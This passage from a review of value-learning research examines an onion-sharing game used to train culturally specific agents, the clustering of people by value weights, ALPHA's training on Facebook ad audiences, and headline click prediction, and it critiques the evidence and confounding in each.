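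The other test replaced onions with money. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer neighbour with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the agent decides whether to donate a unit. Occasionally the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the neighbour only 2. The agent earns 1 point for each step at which it has money and loses 1 point when it runs out. While its neighbour has money, the "White" agent earns a further 0.08 points and the "Latino" agent a further 0.27. Both numbers come from the onion game.

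Either agent loses about 2 points for each step it has no money, because it fails to earn a point and also takes a penalty. Ignoring discounting for delay, the "White" agent should accept such a step only if this keeps its neighbour solvent for 25 more steps, while about seven are enough for the "Latino" agent. After training in the new task, the "Latino" agent did donate more often than the "White" agent, and both gave more when they were rich and their neighbour was broke.

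This is weaker evidence of a general value than it may appear. The researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" corresponds to "the other person has money", and "onions in the pot" to "I have money". After they carried over the two numbers, it was to be expected that the agent with the larger number would give more. The other chef could also fetch its own onions, so the first feature did not measure only generosity.

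Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias, and they call their work a proof of concept. They also propose a missing test, in which Latino and White people would play the donation game. If the people did not differ as the agents did, the agents would be culturally misaligned. The researchers give a reason to expect some failures. In earlier work by Lee Cronk, Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

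### Other reasons to share an onion

How much participants shared depended on how they had just been treated. Those who received onions in the second round shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. In the first round, the only one in which the gap between the groups was statistically significant, Latino participants had shared about 1.7 times as much as White participants. One minute of generous treatment therefore changed people's play by roughly as much as that gap.

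An agent trained on the third round would have learned different "values" from the same people. Their values may well have been constant and included a rule such as "help those who help you", but the fitted function could not express this rule because none of the 18 numbers measures whether a player has received help. Someone would have had to think of the rule in advance for the function to include it.

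The stakes were also low, since participants received about $2 however they played and giving away an onion lost them only points. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and they note that real dilemmas rarely offer one obviously kind option. They also did not ask participants what they believed or intended, so a player who ignored the bridge may have cared little about the other chef or may just have been following the stated goal of cooking as many soups as possible.

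Gender also complicates the comparison. Men shared more than women, a difference the researchers describe as twice the size of the cultural one, and women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. At face value, these figures suggest that the different mix of men and women would account for roughly a third of the raw gap between the groups. The cultural difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but they trained the agents on each group's play without these controls, so the "Latino" agent learned from a group with a higher share of men.

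Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, is more optimistic. In a University of Washington announcement, he predicts that the method would scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture, and that a company could use it to fine-tune a model before deploying it in that culture. More data would reduce chance differences between samples, but it would not supply missing features or show why people shared.

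### What a group average hides

Even a perfectly measured average can describe a group's members badly. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that Latino participants shared more than White participants by 0.40 standard deviations on average. If sharing followed a bell curve, a random Latino participant would share more than a random White participant about 61% of the time. By the usual formula, group membership explains about 4% of the variation in sharing. Gender, age, race and politics together explained 8%.

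As an invented example, suppose sharers give away 0.6 onions per soup and all other players give away 0.05. If 35% of Latino participants and 16% of White participants were sharers, the group averages would be 0.24 and 0.14, and the spread within each group would be close to what the researchers measured. An agent that shared the Latino average of 0.24 onions per soup would then behave like nobody in either group, including the 65% of Latino participants who hardly share.

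The real players were surely more varied than this, but the example shows that pooling hides differences between players. Distributional pluralism requires the mix of behaviour within a population, and steerable pluralism requires a faithful version of each perspective. A reward function fitted to everyone's play as if it came from one person provides neither. Calling it "Latino" also risks turning a modest difference in averages into a stereotype.

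### Separating what a value means from how much it matters

One alternative is to estimate each person's priorities before forming groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means in a particular setting from the weight a person gives it. They call the meaning a grounding and the resulting order of preferences a value system.

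In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway that uses less fuel. The grounding scores each route for efficiency and sustainability, and the driver's weights combine the scores. If she cares twice as much about efficiency, the totals are:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
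| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A person may take the highway even though it is less efficient and she values efficiency more than whatever the highway offers. An observer who looked only at which value her choice favoured would rank the two values in the wrong order.

The method learns the weights from behaviour, but it needs annotation to learn what each value means (the grounding). For the grounding, people compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and say how much more sustainable, for example, one is than the other. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these judgements, using the same formula as RLHF's reward models. To learn the weights, the method observes a driver's choices and adjusts the weights until a simulated driver with those weights behaves in the same way.

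Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose true weights they knew. In one test, firefighters had to balance professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against saving lives whatever the consequences. The method recovered their weights almost exactly, and the learned models agreed with the true ones on over 99% of comparisons between courses of action.

The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced every driver's routes but sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort a third and efficiency two-thirds, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. This is the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning again, although here every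 value has an agreed meaning. A planner who relied on the estimates would wrongly expect this driver to accept a slightly slower road for the sake of the environment.

These tests show that the algorithm works when people fit its assumptions, but they don't show whether real people do. The simulated people combined their values by addition and considered other motives only to break ties. The algorithm also had access to each simulated person's complete policy, whereas a real observer would have only a sample of choices.

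### Grouping people by their weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a population. Its algorithm learns one shared grounding and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights. It starts with pairs of behaviours that every person has compared, both overall and on each value separately. It assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall preferences, adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new clusters, and repeats. Meanwhile, it trains an agent to act on any given set of weights, and people continue to compare new examples of the agent's behaviour.

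Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by how accurately each person's cluster predicts that person's preferences. They call this representativeness, but it differs from the survey measure of the same name. They also check how often the two most similar clusters disagree, because clusters that never disagree are redundant.

They again used simulated people: 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights among them, and 28 car users with 14 sets. The car users cared about reaching their destination, keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumps. The table shows how many of their preferences each method predicted correctly on comparisons held back from the initial data.

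| Method | Firefighters | Car users |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering with follow-up questions | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Clustering without follow-up questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing algorithm without built-in clustering | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The new algorithm described 14 sets of weights fairly well with far fewer clusters, using four or five for the firefighters and four to six for the car users. It was less successful with the values' meanings, as its grounding for comfort matched only 75% of the car users' judgements. In both tests, the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons, and occasionally two clusters led to identical behaviour.

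The number of follow-up questions is a serious obstacle to using this method with real people. With the published settings, the firefighter test requires about 1.3 million pairwise judgements, or roughly 88,000 from each simulated firefighter. The method currently replaces one kind of annotation with a large amount of another, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

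*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested the clustering in an earlier version of the method on real people's choices between train routes. But that version learns from stated preferences between pairs of options, which are closer to survey answers than to records of journeys. The researchers have yet to test the method on real sequences of actions.

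Clustering would still fix an important fault in the onion study. It could put sharers of both ethnicities in one cluster and non-sharers in another, so that ethnicity affected only how likely a person was to belong to each cluster. An agent could then serve a new user according to her own behaviour rather than her ethnic group's average. This would be hard with the existing data because each participant carried only about ten onions in the first round. Fixed weights also could not explain why people shared more after receiving help, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting the weights vary with context.

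A shared grounding is the hardest assumption to defend for pluralistic alignment. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that it may fail in multicultural societies, and note that fairness can mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of work. In the onion game, someone who understands fairness as an equal division of work would help the disadvantaged chef at once, while someone who understands it as give and take might wait until she had received an onion herself. A model that defined fairness as equal work would wrongly infer from the first round that the second person cared less about fairness.

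## What advertising audiences teach a language model

The onion game supplied a few minutes of play from each of 300 people. Advertising platforms hold far more records, and *ALPHA* is the most direct attempt so far to use them in place of annotation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained language models on which groups saw which ads. They conclude that these models reflect people's opinions better than models trained on expert-annotated data. The trained models match opinion surveys slightly better than the models they started from, but it is much less clear that the audience data explains the improvement.

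### What the ad library records

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a public library of ads. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected 1,474,367 of them from 122,636 advertisers. For each ad, they had the text, the dates, the approximate spending, the number of impressions (times the ad appeared on a screen), and a breakdown of the audience by age, gender and US state. They turned pictures and videos into written descriptions so a language model could read them.

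Bhattacharyya and colleagues divided each group's share of an ad's audience by its share of the population in the 2020 census, because larger groups see more of every ad. For an Adobe ad, California received 16% of the impressions, more than any other state. About 12% of Americans live there, so its ratio was 1.3. If Utah, with 1% of the population, received 2% of the impressions, its ratio would be 2 and it would rank above California. The researchers treat a high ratio as a sign that a group is "genuinely more interested".

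They also describe their data as likes, shares and comments, but the library doesn't include any of these. Meta's documentation page *Archived Ad* lists fields for the age, gender and region of the accounts an ad reached, but none for how people responded. For American audiences, Meta provides these breakdowns only for ads about social issues, elections or politics. An ad that never reached the European Union is available only if it falls into that category, according to *Ad Library API*, Meta's guide to downloading the data.

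Meta's category *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* is broad. It includes any ad about a candidate, an election or a social issue, and the published examples from the dataset range from a campaign against human trafficking to an offer on a Nissan car. Ads about social issues are probably more directly related to opinions than ads for shoes, but they also contain a lot of text about those issues, so a model could learn about opinions from the text and ignore who saw the ads.

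### Why an ad reaches one group more than another

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget. An algorithm then decides which eligible users see the ad, favouring those it predicts will respond. So an ad may reach mostly men because the advertiser asked for men, because the algorithm predicted that men would click, or because men were cheaper to reach. Suppose men and women like an ad equally, but a thousand views by men cost $10 and a thousand views by women cost $15, because more advertisers are competing for women. If Facebook spends half the budget on each group, 60% of the views will be by men. The census correction would not remove this difference, so the ad would appear to interest men more.

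*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) describes tests on Facebook in which the advertiser's budget and the ad's content each affected which groups saw an ad, even when the targeting was highly inclusive. The paper attributes this partly to market effects and partly to Facebook's predictions of relevance. Mislove (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, reports a similar experiment with political ads. The price of reaching a user depended on whether the politics Facebook inferred for that user matched the ad, which made it harder for campaigns to reach people with different views.

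A newer study covers many more ads but is observational. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed over 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections, focusing on ads that did not target either gender. After they controlled for content, timing, age targeting, country and other factors, men's share of the views minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, which corresponds to about 3 extra points in men's share. The study cannot show how much of this comes from the algorithm and how much from men's greater interest.

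In defence of *ALPHA*, the algorithm bases its predictions on users' past behaviour, so an audience is an indirect record of what people click, and populist parties in Europe do attract a mostly male electorate. But a model trained on audiences learns Facebook's guesses about each group, mixed with the advertisers' guesses and the prices in the ad market. Researchers could separate out some of these influences with the dataset described in Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, which covers advertisers' targeting choices for political and social-issue ads and is open to approved researchers.

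Click rates would be a better record of behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares texts that an advertiser ran while keeping the rest of the ad the same. The text with the higher click rate counts as the preferred one, and the resulting pairs train a reward model with the same formula as RLHF. A click rate is a share of the people who saw the text, so it depends much less on how widely Facebook showed that text. However, these rates show only which wording attracts more clicks and don't reveal what different groups value.

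### Similar audiences and similar opinions

Before training any models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether groups that see similar ads also hold similar opinions. *Align Via Actions*, an earlier version of the paper that calls the dataset AVA50M, explains the method. The researchers ranked the states for each ad by their corrected share of the audience, and counted two states as similar if both tended to rank highly for the same ads. They measured similarity of opinion by comparing the groups' answers to Pew surveys. The two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.87 across pairs of regions (0.83 in the earlier version) and 0.65 across pairs of age-gender groups.

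The first figure may be based on very little data. The earlier version shows the similarity of opinion between four regions, which make only six pairs. If the correlation comes from those six pairs, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.99, even if we treat the pairs as independent.

A strong correlation would also not show that ads reveal opinions. Groups close in age would have similar opinions and similar tastes in music, so a record of their favourite songs would probably pass the same test. But nobody could work out from the songs alone which group was more opposed to abortion.

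Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups can also give the wrong answer, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have 100 people each, and some of them see an ad for electric cars:

| | People who saw the ad | Support for a jet-fuel tax among them | Support among everyone else | Support in the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
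| State A | 40 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 70% |
| State B | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 29 of 90 (32%) | 30% |

In both states, people who saw the ad are less likely to support the tax than other residents, perhaps because Facebook showed the ad to wealthy people who fly a lot. But State A has both more people who saw the ad and more people who support the tax than the other state, so someone who had only the state totals might conclude that people who see the ad tend to support the tax.

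Group totals may be good enough for predicting a group's opinions, which most of *ALPHA*'s tests require, but they are a poor basis for guessing what one user thinks. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) instead use a person's earlier opinions to predict later ones.

The library also leaves out many of the groups in *ALPHA*'s tests. It reports age and gender together but region separately, so it does not show how many women in Texas saw an ad. It has no data on the audience's income, education or political party, although the tests cover all three. Any information the models have about those groups must come from the text of the ads, indirect inference or their earlier training.

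### Four exercises

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turned the ads into four kinds of exercise. In each, the model reads a prompt and learns to produce the right answer. The examples come from the earlier version:

- Writing an ad for an audience. The prompt describes a Goldman Sachs ad that ranked highest in Maryland, Louisiana and Alabama, and gives keywords such as "women" and "investing". The answer is the original text, which is about investing in Black women.
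- Predicting the audience. The prompt contains a BuzzFeed ad that calls for investment in public transport, and the answer is Massachusetts, New York and Vermont.
- Adapting an ad for another group, which the researchers call transcreation. A Johnson & Johnson ad for its annual health report did well with women. The answer is a plainer announcement of the same report, which did well with men.
- Making an ad more effective, which they call transsuasion. A DoorDash ad for a sushi restaurant in Miami did badly with people aged 25 to 34, and the answer is a DoorDash ad that did better with them.

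The DoorDash example shows how noisy this data is. Both ads promise to donate a meal for every order in June, but they name different restaurants, and the first is for Miami while the second is for San Francisco. The difference in audience may come from DoorDash's targeting or from who lives in each city, and it is hard to see what the model could learn from it about the values of people in their late twenties.

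The dataset contains 58.5 million exercises. About 85% are transcreation or transsuasion exercises, which use pairs of similar ads from the same advertiser. One ad can appear in many pairs, so the evidence is much less extensive than the total suggests. About 16% of the exercises vary an ad's budget or number of impressions rather than its audience.

The researchers fine-tuned four Meta chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They mixed in two other datasets, ShareGPT (conversations people had with ChatGPT) and CBC (an earlier set of behavioural data).

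Llama's chat models had already been trained on human annotation, including through RLHF, so *ALPHA* tests what behavioural data adds to annotation. To test whether behavioural data can replace annotation, researchers would have to start with models trained only to predict text.

### Scoring a model against a survey

The most important tests use OpinionQA, a set of Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues put together, and OpinionQA-XL, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' expansion of it to 14,554 questions. The researchers give the model a question with lettered answers, record the probability it assigns to each letter, leave out refusals and rescale the rest to add up to 100%.

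Representativeness is the score $1-W/(N-1)$ from the start of the report, averaged over all questions. Steerability applies the same score to a particular group $G$:

$$S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{c}\left(1-\frac{W(D_m(q;c),D_G(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of options for question $q$, $D_m$ and $D_G$ are the model's and the group's distributions of answers, and $c$ is the method of telling the model which group to represent. Santurkar and colleagues tried three methods: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. If these score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.83 on a question, the formula uses the highest score, 0.85.

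One question asks how people feel about the future of the United States in 2050. Suppose the answers are as follows (the percentages are invented):

| | Very optimistic | Somewhat optimistic | Somewhat pessimistic | Very pessimistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 15% | 40% | 30% | 15% | |
| Confident model | 5% | 75% | 15% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.92 |

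We find $W$ for the confident model by adding up the percentages from left to right and comparing the running totals. After the first three options, the public's totals are 15, 55 and 85, and the model's are 5, 80 and 95. The gaps of 10, 25 and 10 points add up to 0.45 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.45/3 = 0.85.

The model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers scores higher, even though it uses no information about the public and the confident model correctly identifies the most common answer. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a model's score just by making it less certain. Santurkar and colleagues found that one OpenAI model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, which leaves plenty of room for such a gain. They also warned developers against indiscriminately optimising for their measures.

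*ALPHA*'s other tests cover more countries and periods. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions from international surveys. Americans have answered many of the same questions in the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972, and the model has to answer as someone in a particular year. CultureBank contains 23,000 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit, one of which is that tipping is not customary in Japan. GPT-4 judges how well the model's answers agree with these descriptions. In CultureNLI, the model decides whether one statement follows from another, and its answers count as correct if they match those of American or Indian annotators.

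### A few points

The paper's main results table shows small improvements on most tests. The scores below are out of 100, and each arrow points from a chat model's original score to its score after training on ads.

| Parameters | OpinionQA-XL: representativeness | OpinionQA-XL: steerability | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI: United States | CultureNLI: India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.6 → 85.2 | 79.1 → 82.0 | 83.6 → 86.7 | 39.2 → 47.1 | 39.5 → 43.9 |
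| 8 billion | 83.9 → 85.2 | not given | 87.0 → 88.3 | 39.2 → 42.1 | 39.5 → 43.4 |
| 13 billion | 81.2 → 85.8 | 81.1 → 83.5 | 84.0 → 87.3 | 60.1 → 62.3 | 61.7 → 66.4 |
| 70 billion | 85.1 → 86.7 | 82.4 → 83.2 | 83.6 → 86.3 | 69.7 → 73.9 | 68.9 → 73.7 |

Three of the four models gained about 1.5 points or less in representativeness. On a question with four options, a gain of 1.5 points moves the model's answers less than a twentieth of a step closer to the public's. The model with 13 billion parameters gained the most, but it also started with the lowest score.

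Not all the results favoured *ALPHA*. The 8-billion-parameter model's CultureBank scores did not change, and its skew on GlobalOpinionQA worsened from 1.59 to 1.89. Skew presumably measures how unevenly a model matches different countries. GPT-4o scored 80.0 on the American part of CultureNLI, ahead of the best *ALPHA* model. Vicuna, a version of Llama that other researchers trained on ChatGPT conversations, beat the 7-billion-parameter *ALPHA* model on both parts of that test.

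Errors in the paper make some of these figures hard to trust. The 13-billion-parameter model's CultureNLI score is 91.88 in the text, but the table lists 62.26 and 66.44 for the two parts. In the CultureBank columns, several models have the same pair of scores to two decimal places. That is very unlikely to happen by chance on such a large test, so those columns deserve little weight.

The claim to beat annotated data also rests on a weak comparison. The table's only models trained on annotated data used CultureBank, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter chat model's representativeness from 83.6 to 82.7. The table has no model trained on opinion surveys, although Suh and colleagues found that such training brought predictions much closer to people's answers.

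Starting from chat models does not explain *ALPHA*'s gains, at least for the two models with published figures. Before chat training, the 13-billion and 8-billion-parameter models scored 80.5 and 83.7 in representativeness, slightly below their chat versions. This comparison matters because chat models may be unusually easy to improve. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models from three families predicted people's responses in psychology experiments less well after such training than before it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites Suh and colleagues for a similar result on opinions.

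Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested the models on surveys from March to August 2023, after the chat models' training data ended, so that the models could not have memorised the results. The gains were 1.5 points for the 7-billion model, 1.2 for the 8-billion, 1.8 for the 13-billion and 0.2 for the 70-billion. But the ads used to train the *ALPHA* models may run up to June 2023, so they could cover events missing from the chat models' training data. Fresh data is an advantage of behavioural traces, but recent news articles might have helped as much. It is also unclear which surveys the test used, because the earlier version of the paper gives the same number of questions for OpinionQA-XL but an end date of November 2022.

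All the models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved substantially since then, and the paper gives no evidence that training on ads would still help.

### Whether the audiences made a difference

The most informative experiment would be to pair each ad with the audience of another ad chosen at random, then train a second model in the same way. If that model improved just as much, the first model's gains could not have come from knowing which audience saw which ad. *ALPHA* reports no such control in its main text.

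Some of the published results suggest that the models learned little about audiences. In the earlier version, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether the Llama 2 models could predict the audience of ads they had not seen before:

| What the model had to predict | Random guessing | Chat models | After training on ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 45–57% | 59–63% |
| Age group | 14% | 19–22% | 23–24% |
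| State | 2% | 9–11% | 6–8% |

Training improved predictions of gender, hardly improved predictions of age, and made predictions of the state worse. The models became much better at writing text that resembled the real ads, but they could have learned this from the ads alone.

Another experiment left out one region at a time. Leaving out the West reduced the models' match with people in the West by 4.6 points, with the South by 4.9, and with the other two regions by about 4.5. The western data's contribution was therefore not specific to the West. If the models had learned regional opinions from regional audiences, the match should have fallen mainly in the West.

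The amount of data also mattered surprisingly little. To see which kind of exercise helped most, the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on only 50,000 exercises of one kind at a time. Transsuasion exercises alone raised its representativeness from 81.2 to 84.8. The full dataset, more than a thousand times larger, raised it only to 85.8. On the Indian part of CultureNLI, the model scored higher after training only on predicting audiences than after training on the full dataset (68.4 against 66.4). If the models were gradually learning what each group believes from millions of weak clues, one would expect the rest of the data to help much more.

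The GSS results are the hardest to explain as learning about audiences. The survey's questions go back to 1972, and the 70-billion-parameter model's ability to answer as someone from a given year improved by 4.1 points. Facebook ads from around 2020 don't record what audiences thought in the 1970s. The model probably already contained some information about older opinions, and the training made its answers reflect that information better or made them less extreme.

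Independent evidence indicates that models contain more information about opinions than their answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang examined models' internal states instead of their answers. Across 22 demographic groups, using the internal states improved the match with people's answers by 52–66%, about as much as fine-tuning did. Training on ads may similarly draw out what a model had already learned from books and websites. This would still be useful, but almost any suitable text might then have the same effect.

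The chat data that the researchers mixed in may also explain some of *ALPHA*'s gains, but not all of them. Vicuna was trained on similar ChatGPT conversations, so its scores give a rough idea of their effect. On American surveys, Vicuna was much less representative than the Llama 2 chat models, so the conversations probably did not produce *ALPHA*'s gains there. On GlobalOpinionQA, however, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 87.0 and the *ALPHA* model of the same size scored 87.3, so most of *ALPHA*'s improvement on that test could have come from the conversations.

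### American ads and other cultures

Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained their models only on English-language ads for American audiences, but the models' scores on international surveys and Indian norms also rose. The researchers suggest that the American public is so diverse that its behaviour contains patterns from many cultures.

This seems unlikely to be the reason. American audiences include many people with ties to India, but the library records only age, gender and region, so the models had no data on which ads those people had seen. If the models had mainly learned about American culture and only incidentally about India, they should have improved more on the American part of CultureNLI, but three of the four improved more on the Indian part. The simplest explanation is that the training made them better at this kind of task in general.

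A direct test would need behavioural data from other countries. In the earlier version, the researchers planned a dataset of 500 million ads from over 50 countries in 20 languages. Collecting political ads in Europe is now harder because Meta no longer allows ads about social issues, elections or politics in the EU, except for voting information from election authorities. For other ads in the EU, Meta's ad library reports the audience's age, gender and country. A European version could therefore use ordinary ads to compare countries, but these ads would be less direct evidence of opinions.

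### Surveys as the standard

*ALPHA* aims to reduce the need for surveys and other annotation, but its main tests measure success by agreement with surveys. In the earlier version, the researchers cite the fall in Pew's response rates, from 43% in the 1990s to below 4% in 2024, as a problem. If the few people who still answer are unusual, a model that matches their answers may not match the public's views.

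The test also cannot measure one of the main supposed advantages of behavioural data, which is that it can show what people really think when they tell pollsters what sounds respectable. A model that learned those views from behaviour would disagree with the surveys and score lower. A fairer test would compare how well a model trained on audiences and one trained on surveys predict outcomes that come from neither polls nor ads, such as the results of local referendums.

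## Clicks, likes and watch time on real platforms

The audiences in *ALPHA* reflected Facebook's decisions about whom to show each ad, as well as people's own interests. Headline tests remove most of this problem. A publisher randomly assigns readers different headlines for the same article and counts the clicks, so a large difference in click rates almost certainly comes from the wording. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of these tests between 2013 and 2015. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used them to measure how much a language model can learn about clicks from past clicks.

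### Picking the winning headline

Jung and An took pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates for the same article, and had models pick the headline with the higher rate. They trained the models on headline tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on 2,892 pairs from later tests.

| Model | Pairs it got right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
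| Anthropic's Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple statistical classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The first and last rows are the same model before and after training. Better prompting did not come close to closing the gap. Opus reached 73.7% on a sample of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length and took a majority of five votes. Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, reached 71.2% on the full test when shown ten similar pairs and their winners before each answer.

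The training method is the one Suh and colleagues used for surveys, with clicks in place of survey answers. The prompt lists up to eight headlines for an article, gives each a letter and asks which one readers clicked the most. If headline $j$ had $n_j$ impressions and $c_j$ clicks, its target share is

$$q_j=\frac{c_j/n_j}{\sum_k c_k/n_k}$$

and training adjusts the probabilities $p_j$ that the model gives to the letters so as to reduce

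$$\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

In one pair, the headlines had click rates of 1.20% and 0.27%. If they were the only two on the list, their target shares would be 82% and 18%. A model that matched these shares would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each headline 50% would have a loss of 0.22. The target shares depend only on the ratio between the click rates, so a popular topic doesn't raise a headline's share.

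The winner of that pair was "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." The loser was "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Opus and the untrained Qwen3-8B both picked the loser, and both also misjudged the effect of question marks across the test pairs. Having a question mark had a correlation of −0.17 with winning. Its correlation with being picked was +0.08 for the untrained model, which favoured headlines with question marks, and −0.07 for Opus, which disfavoured them too weakly. For the trained model it was −0.18, close to the correlation with winning.

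Jung and An say the untrained model repeats people's stated preferences, but they didn't survey any readers. People may say they like headlines with questions, or the model may have learned that idea from something else.

The model clearly learned something about clicks, but it is much harder to say what it learned about readers. The typical headline had a click rate of about 1%, and even the winning Batman headline reached only 1.2%. The archive also doesn't record who clicked, so a model trained on it can't learn how one group's interests differ from another's. People often click on a headline because it leaves something out, then regret it. Jung and An say that they predict clicks, not benefit to the reader, and warn that the model could be used to write clickbait.

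### News, videos and likes

Training was less useful for some other kinds of behaviour. Jung and An used logs from the news site MSN to test whether a model could tell which of up to five articles a particular reader had clicked. Guessing would be right about 22% of the time. When the models also saw the titles of the reader's last ten clicks, Sonnet was right 38.6% of the time without such training, and the trained Qwen3-8B was right 38.1% of the time. In an earlier sample, the reader's history had raised both models' scores by about nine points, so it helped much more than training on other people's clicks.

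For watch time, the model had to predict which of two short videos a user had watched for longer. The trained model was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding the user's viewing history barely improved its accuracy. The model had access only to the videos' captions, but people presumably keep watching because of what is in the video.

The trained model did better at predicting which videos had many likes per view. Given written descriptions of four frames from each of 200 new videos, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Sonnet. But a platform's algorithm had chosen who saw those videos, so the model may partly have learned what kind of video the algorithm shows to people who often click "like".

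### Learning from ordinary logs

Most companies have far more ordinary logs than randomised tests, and those logs contain misleading patterns. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) demonstrates this with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, then trained a model to prefer answers with higher scores.

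The original model used the word "Happy" in 1% of its answers. A model trained only to imitate the altered answers used it in 14%, or about one day in seven. The model trained on scores used it in 21%. It had learned to associate the greeting with good answers, although the greeting had no effect on the scores.

A similar error could easily distort what a model learns about values. If a platform's religious users are most active on Sundays, Sunday's posts will seem especially attractive to religious readers, regardless of topic.

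Ordinary logs still contain useful information. Loghmani also used the Upworthy archive, but kept only one headline from each test, as if the publisher had never tried an alternative. A model trained on these headlines and their click rates scored 0.74 at ranking headlines from real tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the full tests scored 0.82.

Some of this gap may be due to the amount of training data rather than randomisation, because the first model had only about 26% as many headlines to learn from. In Jung and An's experiment, cutting the number of tests to a quarter lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 77.8%. That drop is similar in size to this gap, although the two studies used different models and measures.

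More worryingly, a company with only logs would have had no sign of the problem. Developers normally hold back some data and choose the training settings that work best on it. One such setting is a penalty that stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. The best penalty was 18,000 on the held-back log data but 50,000 in real tests. The held-back data had the same seasonal patterns as the training data, so a model that learned those patterns scored well on it. A company relying on that score would have chosen the weaker penalty.

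Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, treats an outcome $y$ as the sum of the text's real effect, the effect of outside factors and random noise:

$$y = g(\text{text}) + h(\text{outside factors}) + \text{noise}$$

It estimates $h$ and subtracts it before training. Loghmani tested the method on simulated sports news, where a headline's performance was $s + 0.1p$ plus noise, $s$ being how positive the headline is and $p$ the popularity of the story. In the harder version, sad stories were more popular, and $p$ fell by 10.5 for each unit of $s$. In the logs, performance therefore fell by 0.05 on average for each unit of $s$ (1 − 1.05 = −0.05), so positive headlines appeared to do slightly worse, even though they did better than less positive headlines on equally popular stories.

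The original model's headlines had an average positivity of 0.45. Training on the raw outcomes raised this only to 0.49, while DeconfoundLM raised it to 0.85, close to the 0.88 that Loghmani got by training on a noisy measure of positivity itself. But DeconfoundLM can only remove factors that someone has thought of and recorded. Unlike Loghmani in the simulation, a company trying to learn people's values from clicks would not know which factors to remove.

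Annotation has a version of this problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list confounding by user characteristics among the persistent difficulties in training reward models. For example, if most people who ask a chatbot about prayer are religious, their ratings of its answers are weak evidence of what a secular person would want. With annotation, a developer can at least assign the same questions to different kinds of people, which is much harder to do with clicks.

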